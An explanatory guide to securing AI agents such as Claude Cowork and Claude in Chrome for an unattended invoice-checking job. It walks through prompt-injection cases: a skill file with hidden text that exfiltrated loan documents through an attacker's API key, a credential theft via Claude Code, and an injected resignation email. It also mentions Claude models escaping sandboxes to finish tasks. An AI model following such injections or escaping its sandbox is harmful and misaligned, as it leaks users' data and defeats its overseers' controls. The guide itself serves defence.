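When the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop out. In local sessions since then, the desktop app has read and written files directly, under its own permission checks, while commands and code have run in the virtual machine. Anthropic judges that this change reduced security only slightly, but a fault in the app's checks would expose files that the virtual machine would once have hidden.

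On 7 July, Anthropic's *Release notes* announced sessions that run remotely, and TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* reported that the cloud would be the default, with local sessions still available. On 6 October, Anthropic removed the option for users on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans to run new tasks only on their own computers. They can still finish tasks they had already started locally. Their scheduled tasks moved to the cloud automatically.

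Team and Enterprise organisations with existing desktop installations can still run sessions locally and can turn cloud sessions off. Users of the new version that merges chat and Cowork don't have that choice, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*.

Even when a session ran locally, any text the model read from a file left the computer, because the model has always run elsewhere. Harmonic Security notes that the records Enterprise customers can retrieve include this text, because Anthropic captures it as requests reach its servers. The October change also moved the running of code and the handling of whole files off the computer. A firm whose contracts forbid sending invoices to an outside processor would have had a problem even before that change.

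People who still want tasks to run on their own computer can use Claude Code, which Anthropic now recommends for this. It is a poor substitute for Cowork if they want to limit the agent. Anthropic's *Navigating the Claude desktop app* describes Cowork as limited to the folders a user shares, whereas Claude Code has full access to the file system. Claude Code also has a sandbox for commands that allows reading, restricts writing to the working folder, and blocks the network by default.

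In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions but also asked it to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents out. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that training and content checks were of little use here because the request came from the user, and that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

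### Sandboxes and their network limits

The tokens for connectors never enter the temporary sandbox of a cloud session, so a malicious program running there couldn't steal the token for the firm's mailbox. (The invoice agent can still use the mailbox, because Anthropic's servers make those calls outside the sandbox.)

All traffic from the sandbox to the internet passes through a proxy, a program that relays or refuses each request. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, where the agent's code can't change it, and allows only addresses on a list. According to Harmonic Security, new Enterprise organisations start with no network access, while personal plans start with it on. Team plans allow only sites that host software packages, but Harmonic found that Anthropic's documentation contradicts itself on this point, so administrators should check the actual setting.

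Comparing an invoice with a contract doesn't require the internet, so the firm can turn off network access for the sandbox. A change to this setting applies only to sessions started afterward. The restriction doesn't cover web search or connectors, which use other routes.

Sandboxes can fail. Anthropic says it has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape one to finish a task. It also found that the widely used isolation software it relied on had held up well, but a proxy it had built itself had failed.

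Isolation also makes monitoring harder for the firm's security staff, because the monitoring tools that many companies install on their computers can't track activity inside Cowork's virtual machine or in cloud sessions. Anthropic has a beta setting for installing a monitoring vendor's sensor in Cowork, which may make some of this activity visible.

### PromptArmor's demonstration

Two days after Cowork's launch, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated a theft of local files that the proxy failed to prevent. Willison (2026) drew attention to it on 14 January.

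In the demonstration, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a Word file found online. The file looks like a "skill", a set of instructions that teaches Claude how to do a kind of task, but it also contains hidden text. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the documents with the new skill, Claude reads the hidden text and follows it. Claude uploads a loan document, with financial figures and partial social security numbers, to an account that the attacker controls, and Cowork never asks the user for approval.

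The sandbox blocked almost every outside address, but it had to allow Anthropic's own service because Cowork can't work without it. That service also accepts file uploads, and the attacker's instructions included a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The proxy let the file through because the request was going to a permitted address.

PromptArmor demonstrated this on Claude Haiku. It then used the same route in a different scenario to get Claude Opus 4.5, which it describes as more resistant to injection, to leak customer records. The company sells monitoring for AI products, so it gains from alarming results, but Anthropic later confirmed the mechanism. According to PromptArmor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the flaw in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Cowork then extended this known flaw to people's local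 folders, which is harder to excuse than an oversight in a new product.

*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported on 16 January that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic later described the fix in an engineering post, crediting an unnamed outside report. In May, Willison recognised the leak described in the post as the one he had covered in January. A second proxy, inside the virtual machine, now intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry that machine's own session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key.

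This description covers the virtual machine on a user's computer. For cloud sessions, Anthropic's architecture overview describes the list of permitted addresses but doesn't mention a check on whose account receives a file. Anthropic may well make the same check there, and a firm with sensitive files could reasonably ask whether it does.

Anthropic now says an entry on such a list is better understood as a "capability grant", because it permits every function available at that address. Suppose the invoice firm allows a file-sharing site so that the agent's code can download one template. The code could also upload invoices to anyone's account on that site. An administrator reviewing the list should ask what a stranger with an account at each address could receive.

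### Local extensions

Desktop extensions and some plugins include MCP servers that run on the user's computer with the same permissions as any other program the user starts, so neither the folder grant nor the sandbox restricts them. An extension that connects Claude to the firm's accounting package could also open the payroll folder, even if nobody has connected that folder to Cowork.

Anthropic once ran local MCP servers inside the virtual machine but moved them out because they were harder to audit there, they broke when the machine was updated, and some had to talk to other programs on the computer, such as databases. Those are good reasons, but the move leaves the person installing an extension with most of the responsibility. Harmonic Security quotes Anthropic as saying it "doesn't security-audit or manage any MCP server". On Enterprise plans, an optional scan looks for malicious content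 in skills and plugins, but Harmonic says the scan skips MCP servers.

A local program has one advantage over a remote connector. The firm can inspect its code and keep using the version it inspected, whereas the operator of a remote server can change what the server does at any time. A small firm without a programmer will benefit little from this advantage.

Two separate settings control local MCP servers. Turning off "Allow local MCP servers" stops the servers that users add themselves, but desktop extensions can still run their own unless an administrator also chooses "Block all desktop extensions". Sources disagree about whether extensions are enabled by default. Anthropic's configuration page lists them as enabled, while Harmonic reports that on Team and Enterprise plans they don't load unless an administrator enables them. It is safer to set the value explicitly than to rely on the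 default.

A cloud session can still use the folder with both switches off, because the desktop app has its own file tools. The invoice agent doesn't need extensions, so the firm loses nothing by blocking them.

### Computer use

Some programs, such as an old accounting package that runs on only one machine, have no connector and no website. With computer use, Claude can operate these programs through the screen. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* says Claude tries a connector first, then a browser, and uses the screen only when it has neither. Working through the screen is slower, and Claude makes more mistakes that way.

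Claude asks for permission before it first uses each application. Users can block applications, and Anthropic blocks some by default, such as those for investment and cryptocurrency. There are no other barriers between Claude and the desktop. It works in the user's real programs, with whatever accounts are signed in.

An agent with permission to use one application can still affect others. If Claude clicks a link in the mail program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never allowed Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the page from opening, which is already an action that reaches beyond the user's computer.

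Claude also takes screenshots to navigate the computer, and these can capture anything visible on the screen, such as a colleague's message that appears while it is working. Closing sensitive windows before a task helps, but requires someone to be at the computer.

Anthropic strongly advises against computer use for financial accounts, contracts and other sensitive information. It trains Claude to avoid risky operations, such as transferring money or deleting files, but says these safeguards can fail. The invoice agent handles contracts and nobody watches its Monday run, so the firm should leave computer use off. Each user on a personal plan decides whether to turn it on. Anthropic is introducing it gradually on Team and Enterprise plans, where an owner has to enable it.

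### Agent accounts in Windows

In its preview of agents for Windows 11, Microsoft gives the agent its own account on the computer. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that the agent's programs run under this account instead of the logged-in user's. Windows can therefore refuse the agent a file just as it refuses one user another user's files, whereas Cowork's folder grant depends on a check in Anthropic's own app.

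The agent works in a separate Windows session alongside the user's own, so it can click through programs while the user carries on working. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes this setup as more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations, while still providing isolation. Cowork's computer use also lets the user keep working on Macs with macOS 15 or later, where Claude works in background windows by default, but Claude still operates the user's own programs.

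The choice of folders in the preview is less precise. *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, a guide on a Windows user forum, describes an earlier version of Microsoft's rules. When the feature was on, an agent that needed personal files got read and write access to six standard folders, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. It could also reach any folder open to every user of the computer.

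Some people worried that turning on AI agents in Windows 11 would hand over their files. On 5 December 2025, Microsoft updated its documentation to say that agents have no access to personal files by default and must ask for it, as Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) reported. TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access* adds that users can allow access permanently instead of answering each time. These rules applied to test versions of Windows, and Microsoft said it was still refining them.

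For the invoice job, Cowork's choice of a single folder is more useful, if the desktop app enforces it correctly. Microsoft's separate account gives better protection against a fault in the agent's software. The two would work well together, because an agent with its own account could have permission to open just one folder.

### Deletion, overwriting and backups

Before Cowork permanently deletes a file, the user must select "Allow" in a permission prompt, even in the mode that skips other approvals. This protects against the simplest accident, in which the agent deletes a file that someone needs.

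The prompt helps only if that person can tell what will be deleted. Anthropic gives the example of a typed command that finds and deletes every file of one type, and says that people who don't program shouldn't have to judge such a command. If the bookkeeper sees a request she can't understand, she should decline it and ask for a list of the files in plain language.

The agent can also destroy data without deleting a file. It might save an empty spreadsheet over a full one, or change correct amounts on a list of invoices. Anthropic promises a prompt for permanent deletion, but not for every change that destroys information. The mode that allows writing but not deletion wouldn't necessarily prevent these mistakes either, because the file still exists afterwards.

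Backups protect against both kinds of loss, and Anthropic recommends keeping them. They need to be outside every folder and drive the agent can change, or the same mistake could damage the backup. A folder that syncs to a cloud drive may copy the damaged file over the good one within minutes, so it counts as a backup only if the service keeps earlier versions and someone at the firm knows how to restore them.

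### Settings for the invoice folder

The firm creates a new folder for invoices and connects nothing else on the computer. The administrator puts the folder's path in `allowedWorkspaceFolders` so nobody can later connect the Documents folder. Staff save copies of new invoices in the invoice folder and keep the originals where the agent can't reach them. Local extensions and computer use are off, and the sandbox has no network access.

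The agent has permission to read and write in the folder because it saves a sheet there that lists each invoice amount beside the contract price. It needs someone's consent to delete a file. Nobody may be available to give that consent at 7 on a Monday, so a member of staff deletes old invoices by hand.

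## Websites where the user is signed in

One of the firm's suppliers posts its invoices on a web portal that has no connector. To collect them, the agent needs a browser where someone has already signed in. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* lists working through such a portal as a typical use.

### How a session cookie works

A website handles each request separately, so it needs a way to recognise the same user from one page to the next. When the bookkeeper logs in to the portal, this happens:

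1. The portal checks her password and any second factor, such as a code from her phone.
2. It records the login and sends her browser a long random value that refers to that record.
3. The browser stores the value in a small piece of data called a session cookie and attaches it to every later request to the portal.
4. The portal looks up the value, finds her account and responds as it would to her.

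The cookie that keeps a user signed in works until the session expires or the user logs out. The technology news site Notebookcheck points out that anyone who has it can enter the account without the password or the second factor.

If an agent in that browser clicks "Place order", the browser sends the same request, with the same cookie, as if the bookkeeper had clicked. The portal usually can't distinguish the two, and its records show her name either way. Some sites check for signs of automated browsing, and OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* warns that they may block its agent. These checks can detect that a program is visiting, but they can't determine whether the bookkeeper wanted the order.

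A connector's token has scopes, which the service enforces. A session usually has none, so the rule for a website is shorter than the one for a connector:

allowed actions = what the account may do on the site ∩ sites the agent may open ∩ actions the agent product permits

Suppose the bookkeeper's portal account can download invoices, place orders, change the delivery address and add users. A connector could ask for permission to read invoices and nothing else. The session gives the agent all four abilities, although the job needs only the first. (For the same reason, a browser signed in to the cloud drive could edit contracts that the read-only connector can't.)

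The portal enforces only the first of the three limits, and the agent product enforces the other two. The best way to restrict a session is therefore to limit the account's rights. Many business sites let a customer create additional users with fewer rights, and a user who can only view invoices would suit this agent. Some sites also require the password again before a sensitive change, but the site's operator decides which changes require it.

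### Three places to run the browser

The agent can use a browser on the provider's computers, a browser inside its own desktop app, or the user's ordinary browser with an extension added. These options differ mainly in which sessions the agent gets.

| Arrangement | Sessions the agent can use | How the user signs in | Does the model see the password? | How long the session lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
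| Remote browser, such as ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | Only those the user starts there | Through a separate secure form | No | Across tasks, until it expires or the user clears it |
| Browser inside the app, such as the one in Claude Cowork | Those the user starts there or imports | In the browser window, or by importing cookies | Importing needs no password; Anthropic gives no assurance about typed ones | Across tasks, until it expires or the user clears it |
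| Extension in the user's browser, such as Claude in Chrome | Any in the browser profile where it runs | Usually long before the task | An existing session needs no password | As long as the user's own session |

### The remote browser

OpenAI has retired ChatGPT agent and replaced it with ChatGPT Work. Its cloud browser runs on a separate computer and doesn't use the tabs, cookies or saved passwords in the user's own browser. When it reaches a login page, the task pauses and ChatGPT shows a sign-in form. A second model first checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the site's address and a preview of the page. The login details go directly to the cloud browser. OpenAI says that the model can't see the username or password and that ChatGPT doesn't store them.

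This keeps the password hidden from the agent, so the agent can't reveal it or try it on another site. But the agent still gets the session, so it can do almost anything in the account that doesn't require entering the password again.

In July 2026, OpenAI still told users to use the cloud browser only on public sites that required neither sign-in nor payment. It added sign-in in August, and sessions now persist for later tasks. A bookkeeper who signs in to a portal to fetch one invoice may leave her account open to a different task a month later. How long it stays open depends largely on when the website ends the session. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes cookies that also carried over between sessions in the retired product. Users of that product took control of the remote browser to log in, and the product stopped taking screenshots until they handed control back.

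During an unattended run, the remote browser keeps working even if the user's computer is off. If the session has expired, however, the task pauses until someone signs in.

### The browser inside the app

Claude Cowork's desktop app has a browser with its own cookies. A new user can sign in to sites one at a time or import cookies from another browser on the computer. An imported cookie copies an existing login, so the site doesn't require a password or a second factor.

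Importing cookies makes it easy to grant too much access. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* explains that every site in the list starts out selected, and that banking, email and sign-in provider sites are labeled and listed first. A bookkeeper who accepts the default selection could give the agent access to her bank, her email and the account she uses to sign in to many others. eesel AI's *Claude Cowork browser*, a guide from a company that sells AI agents, describes those three kinds of site as unselected by default, so the default appears to have changed. Anyone importing cookies should clear the whole list and select only the sites the job needs.

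Cookie import is on by default for organisations, but an owner can turn it off. Anthropic notes that turning it off doesn't remove cookies people have already imported, which remain until they expire or the user clears them. An owner who finds the setting late therefore also has to ask people to clear their browsing data.

The ChatGPT desktop app has a similar browser with separate cookies. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* tells users to enter passwords in the browser and never in the chat. This advice is sensible, but weaker than the cloud browser's assurance that the model can't see passwords.

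### The extension

Claude in Chrome works in the user's own browser with the accounts she is already using. The extension has Chrome's "debugger" permission, which lets Claude click, type and take screenshots, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. OpenAI has a Chrome extension for the same purpose.

The other two arrangements require someone to sign in or import a cookie before the agent can use an account, but the extension may not require this step. The bookkeeper logged in to her bank last week for her own reasons, and the agent can use that session today unless something prevents it.

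As with computer use, Claude's screenshots can capture private information, though here they show only the tabs Claude is working in. The screenshots become part of the conversation, and conversations in the extension's side panel stay in the user's history, which she can open on her other devices.

Other browser extensions are another risk. Travis Media's *Claude for Chrome* (2026) recounts a May 2026 report by Manifold Security that a malicious extension could forge clicks and start Claude tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail. The flaw was still unfixed in mid-July. The forged tasks reached the confirmation screen if the user had approvals switched on, but the newer side panel starts in a mode that approves many actions automatically. A browser that runs an agent should have as few other extensions as possible.

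In a beta feature for Mac, the password manager 1Password can supply a login when Claude in Chrome needs one. The user approves each request with a fingerprint or similar check, and 1Password fills in the form, so the password and one-time code never enter Claude's context. As with OpenAI's form, the agent can then use the signed-in session.

Users can have both of Claude's browsers and choose a preferred one. If that browser is unavailable and the user hasn't asked for it by name, Claude reports the problem and continues in the other. Nobody will read that report during a run scheduled for 7 on a Monday, so a task meant for a browser signed in to one site could continue unnoticed in one signed in to fifty. An owner can prevent this by turning off the browser the firm doesn't use.

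### Site lists, profiles and signing out

By default, ChatGPT's cloud browser asks before it visits a new site. The user can instead let ChatGPT check each address and ask only about suspicious ones, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Rules for individual sites override the general setting.

Claude asks for permission before it first acts on a site. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can also restrict Claude to a list of approved sites, which applies to both the extension and the built-in browser. Unlike a list of forbidden sites, a list of approved sites follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. Anthropic says it has probably missed some sites in the categories it blocks.

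A site list, like the sandbox's list of permitted addresses, doesn't limit what the agent reads or does at an approved site. An approved portal may display messages from outsiders, and an approved webmail site lets the agent send data to anyone. Anthropic says the sandbox's network permissions don't apply to Claude in Chrome, so an administrator has to set the two lists separately.

A separate browser profile limits which accounts an agent can use. Each Chrome profile has its own cookies, so an agent in a profile that is signed in only to the portal can't use a bank session from another profile. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a profile without access to sensitive accounts. In Atlas, OpenAI's browser, people with several ChatGPT accounts have had a separate profile for each since March, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026).

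The profile and the site list protect against different mistakes. If someone wrongly adds the bank to the approved list, the agent finds a login page instead of an open account. If someone signs in to the bank in the wrong profile, the agent still can't open the site because it isn't on the list.

Signing out after a task shortens the time in which something can go wrong. In ChatGPT's settings, the user can clear the cloud browser's cookies for one site or all of them. Clearing cookies also helps after an incident, but if someone has copied the cookie, the website may have to end the session. For tasks that don't need an account, it is better not to sign in at all, and OpenAI recommends using Atlas's logged-out mode.

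When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to sign back in, so the firm has to either leave a session open all week or run the portal step when someone is at work. Leaving the session open is reasonable if the account can only view invoices, but if the portal offers only accounts that can also place orders, the firm should run the step when someone is there.

### Pauses on sensitive pages

Some products make the agent stop at certain sites or actions regardless of what the site list allows. ChatGPT should ask for confirmation before a booking, a payment or another action that is hard to reverse. Claude asks before it enters potentially sensitive information into a page. It also asks before downloading a file, even on sites the user has set to "Always allow".

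*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes when Google's agent pauses for the user. Chrome checks each address against a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banking and medical sites, and asks the user before the agent opens one. It also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause". The pause for sensitive sites is more reliable because an ordinary program can enforce a fixed list even if a web page misleads the model, whereas recognising a consequential action takes judgement, which can fail.

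OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, describes a stricter approval step for purchases. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the seller, items and total, then authorises payment with a fingerprint or face scan. The agent never receives the real card details.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also lists actions Claude must not take under any setting, including making purchases and "completing instructions from emails or web content". The second prohibition is more an aim than a guarantee, because a successful prompt injection makes the model follow such instructions.

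### Limits on moving data between sites

Web browsers have long enforced a same-origin policy, which normally stops a script on one site from reading the user's data on another. An origin is roughly a site's address, including the kind of connection it uses. An agent can get around this separation by reading a page on one site and typing what it found into a form on another.

Google's answer, which Parker calls Agent Origin Sets, gives each task two lists of origins, one that the agent may read from and one that it may both read from and act on. A gating function decides whether each origin is relevant to the task. It doesn't receive untrusted web content, so text on a malicious page can't influence it to add that page's origin to a list. Chrome can also withhold parts of a page from the model, such as an advertisement from an unrelated origin.

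Chrome also restricts model-generated URLs to known, public addresses. A fixed rule is sensible here, given ZombieAgent.

The design is better than a general instruction to stay on task, but a site can be relevant to the task without having permission to receive all the data the agent reads. Suppose the invoice agent opens the firm's contracts in a web drive and the supplier's invoices in the portal. Both origins are relevant. If the drive is on the reading list and the portal is on the reading and acting list, the lists allow the agent to type a competitor's prices from the contracts into the portal's message form. They keep the data from an unrelated site, but not from this supplier. A person would have to decide which data the supplier may receive.

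Google's first version was also simpler than the full design. It tracked only the list of origins where the agent could both read and act. Google Cloud later presented origin limits and a second model, called the User Alignment Critic, as parts of Chrome auto browse, Google's feature for browsing tasks.

The critic approves or rejects each proposed action by comparing it with the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. Anthropic's automatic check can use the latest screenshot, which gives it more context for judging a click but also exposes it to whatever an attacker has put on the page. Neither company has published a test that compares the two designs.

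### How developers find injections

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) explains how OpenAI searches for attacks on its browser agent. The company trained a language model as an attacker using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts.

OpenAI's attacker writes a possible injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had encountered the text and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise the text and retry several times before submitting a final version. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who don't normally see the agent's reasoning.

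In one attack found this way, the attacker put an email in the user's inbox with hidden instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it.

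OpenAI says its automated attacker found strategies that its human testers had missed. Anthropic has said that human researchers consistently do better than automated systems at finding creative attacks. Both can be true, because an automated attacker may find some new methods and miss others that people find. Anthropic now collects attacks from human researchers, automated systems and monitoring of real use. OpenAI's account gives no success rate for its attacker, so it is better evidence about the method than about Atlas's safety.

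### Measured injection rates

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on its new Chrome extension succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards. The test had 123 cases covering 29 scenarios. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) repeated his view that an agentic browser extension is "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely".

The rates have fallen a long way since then. In Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published in 2026, no attack from the original test succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the added safeguards. Anthropic retired that test and built a harder one with attacks from professional testers:

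| Model | Added safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | The strongest available in November 2025, with probes | 16.7% |
| Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 | Probes and a check on each action | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Probes and a check on each action | 0.3% |

The probes scan what Claude reads and warn it about likely attacks. The check compares each action with the user's request and blocks any that don't match. The older probes made little difference to Opus 4.5, so most of the improvement must have come from better models, better probes and the new check. The figures don't separate their effects. Anthropic reviewed the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and judged them all low severity.

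Anthropic's system cards are consistent with this. Anthropic reported that resistance to injection was one of the areas where Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8, in browser use as well as coding and computer use. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. However, it also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The percentages in the table are for models that are no longer the newest, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

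The announcement omits the number of attempts behind the percentages and the number of tries an attacker had at each scenario. Without the number of attempts, a 0% result is hard to interpret. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 3% for 100 attempts and 0.1% for 3,000.

The second number matters because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 0.3%, the chance over 200 attempts is about 45%. This is an illustration and not a forecast for Fable 5, because real attempts aren't independent. An attacker learns from failures, and a provider may notice the repetition.

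### Why rates from different tests don't form a ranking

The measured success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's safety guide for Chrome gives a rate below 0.08% for known effective techniques against the model with its safeguards. In a coding test from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, attacks succeeded 2.09% of the time, according to a summary by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). That is more than 25 times the first rate, but the coding test allowed 200 attempts per scenario with attacks that adapted to the model, so the difference doesn't mean that browsing is safer than coding.

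Tests can also differ in which attacks they count. In Anthropic's newer browser test, the success rates without safeguards include only attacks that reached the model, so an attempt is left out if the agent never opens the malicious page. Fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 than the other models, but those that did succeeded at the highest rate.

Even results on the same test may not be comparable over time. When Anthropic reran its original evaluation, it let the models reason at length before acting, which it hadn't done in November 2025. It also replaced the model that judged success and added a manual review, which reduced false alarms. These changes could explain some of the difference between the two sets of results.

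OpenAI's older figures for ChatGPT agent came from yet another set of attacks, so comparing them with Anthropic's 0% doesn't show which company's agent is safer today. The comparison between Opus 4.5 (17.6%) and Opus 5 (3.8%), both without safeguards, is much better because the same company ran the same attacks and graded them the same way.

These results are good reason to prefer a recent model with every safeguard on, but they don't justify leaving the agent signed in to the user's bank. Anthropic says new attacks may fall outside its tests, and OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. Willison's objection therefore still applies to an agent that can access everything in a person's browser, even if it has become less convincing for an agent that can use only one site.

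### Settings for the supplier's portal

OpenAI lists reconciling invoices among the uses of its cloud browser. Anthropic recommends Claude in Chrome for supplier portals, but its safety guide advises against using the tool for contracts, financial accounts or work accounts with sensitive company data. The supplier portal, unlike the firm's bank, is a defensible exception if the agent's account there can only view invoices, because the supplier already has that information.

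The firm uses the browser inside the Claude desktop app as a separate profile. The computer already has to be on with the app open, because the agent needs the invoice folder. The administrator turns off cookie import and the Chrome extension, which also prevents a run from moving to the bookkeeper's own browser. Someone clears any cookies that staff imported earlier and signs in only to the portal, as the agent's restricted user.

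The approved sites list contains only the portal and its separate sign-in address, if it has one. This list applies to everyone in the organisation, so colleagues can't use Claude's browser for other sites. A small firm can probably accept that, but a larger one might not. The firm should also check that the portal's terms allow automated access, because Anthropic makes the user responsible for complying with them.

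The bookkeeper gives Claude permission to act on the portal before the first Monday run, since nobody will be there to answer a permission request. Claude may still stop before downloading a file, so it reads the invoice amounts on the page and leaves the downloads to staff. If the session has expired, Claude should report that it couldn't check the portal. The firm can test this by signing out before a trial run.

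## Schedules and other triggers that start the agent

The invoice agent has access to the mailbox, the folder and the portal all week, but uses it only while running. Its trigger, a schedule that starts a run every Monday at 7, determines when and how often the agent uses this access, and whether anyone is watching. A trigger is therefore worth reviewing as a separate grant, even when nobody has changed the other settings.

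Suppose the bookkeeper has started the agent by hand for a month. She follows its work on the screen and once stops it when it opens a message unrelated to invoices. Then she puts the same task on a schedule. The connectors, folder and browser session stay the same, but nobody watches the Monday runs, and nobody may be there to answer a request for approval. Anthropic recommends that users watch for suspicious actions, and the schedule removes that safeguard. An outsider who knows the timing can also send a hostile email on Sunday night, when staff are unlikely to see it before the agent does.

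### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Who can set it off | Is its content untrusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Nobody outside, once a user has saved the task | The saved prompt is the user's own, but the agent may then read untrusted content |
| Event, such as a change on GitHub | Anyone who can cause the event, which may include strangers | Yes, if outsiders can write any part of it |
| Message in a channel | Anyone who can post in the channel | It depends on who is there and what they paste |
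| Call from another program | Anyone who holds the token for it | Yes, if the program passes on text from outside |

Anthropic lets a Claude Code task start when someone opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to code stored on GitHub. On a public project, any GitHub user can open one, so a stranger can choose when the agent runs and supply much of what it reads. Strangers would have the same control over the invoice firm's agent if it started whenever an email arrived.

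Filters can narrow which events start a run. In one of Anthropic's examples, a run starts only when a maintainer adds a certain label to the pull request. This works well because an outsider can't normally add the label. A filter on words in the title would be much weaker, since the outsider writes the title. Even with the label, the agent reads a stranger's text, and the maintainer may have missed an instruction hidden in it. Anthropic also limits how many GitHub events can start runs in an hour and drops the rest.

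OpenAI says a builder can have an agent answer only when someone mentions its name in a Slack channel, instead of answering every message. This prevents accidental runs, but anyone in the channel can still type the name. OpenAI suggests using a trusted channel with only company employees, especially if the agent's shared connections use someone's personal account. Employees can still bring in untrusted content without meaning to, for example by pasting a supplier's email and asking the agent to deal with it.

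Frequent runs also cost money. OpenAI charges credits for each run and notes that agents in active Slack channels may use more. In April 2026 it offered spending limits for a workspace or a role, but no cap for a single agent. Anyone who can trigger an agent can therefore use up credits that the rest of the firm needs.

### Text that arrives with a call from another program

A program needs a token to start an agent. In Claude Code, each task has its own token, which can start only that task. OpenAI's *Authenticate with Workspace Agent access tokens* describes a token that works only for operations on workspace agents but isn't tied to one agent. Someone who stole this token could probably start any agent that its owner may trigger.

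In both products the caller can send free text with the call. Claude Code wraps this text in a block marked as untrusted, and Claude should ignore any instructions there unless the task's saved prompt tells it to act on them. This means that text sent by someone who has stolen the token reaches the model as data, not instructions. Anthropic's example of a suitable prompt tells Claude to investigate the alert described in the block. A prompt that told Claude to do whatever the block asks would remove this protection. The label is also only text in the model's input and can't enforce anything, so the task still needs limits on what it can do.

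OpenAI's *Trigger workspace agent runs* describes the caller's text as the message passed to the agent and mentions no such label. A program that copied a customer's email into that field would put the customer's words where the user's request normally goes. Sending a fixed instruction with a reference number and having the agent look up the email is safer. The email is still untrusted when the agent reads it, but the fixed instruction defines the task.

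The caller can also name an earlier conversation for the agent to continue, which is convenient for a long exchange with one customer. But a prompt injection in the customer's first message may still be in the agent's context when the fifth arrives.

### A scheduled Claude task from prompt to result

Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* explains how a scheduled task gets its permissions. For the invoice agent, it works like this:

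1. The bookkeeper opens the "Scheduled" page and enters a name, a prompt, an approval mode and a frequency. She can also choose a model and a folder. In the version that merges chat and Cowork, she can describe the task in a conversation and confirm the name, schedule and instructions that Claude proposes.
2. Claude saves the prompt. When the task is due, a new session starts with that prompt as its instructions.
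3. The session can use the connectors and plugins she has set up in Cowork, as it could if she had started the task herself. It can't use bank accounts linked through Anthropic's Personal Finance feature.
4. If she hasn't picked a folder, the task runs on Anthropic's servers whether or not her computer is on. If she has, a setting called "Require this computer" turns on, and the task runs only while the computer is awake and the desktop app is open.
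5. During the run, the task's approval mode applies, along with the permissions for each connector tool.
6. The finished run appears in the list of past runs, where she can open it like any other task.

Picking the folder is better for the invoice agent because the task then doesn't run while the office computer is off. The bookkeeper gets no report, which is easier to notice than a wrong one.

The Cowork form that Anthropic describes has no field for choosing connectors. Claude Code's newer dialog, which also creates tasks for the chat app, has a tab for them. If the firm's version lacks that tab, the firm can create the task in a Claude account that has only the mail and drive connectors.

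An approval mode can also change the effect of a connector permission. According to *2.2 Modes and Governance*, a set of course notes on Claude, a tool that an owner has set to "Needs approval" prompts the user in Manual mode, runs if Claude decides it should in Auto mode, and runs without asking in Skip mode. A blocked tool stays blocked in all three modes. If the notes are right, an owner who wants to be sure that a scheduled run can't use a tool has to block it.

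### Approvals that nobody answers

Users can set a connector tool to "Always ask", so that Claude checks with them before each use. Anthropic says that when a scheduled task needs such a tool, the run may wait for an answer or finish without the tool. It doesn't say what determines which happens, so the firm has to plan for both.

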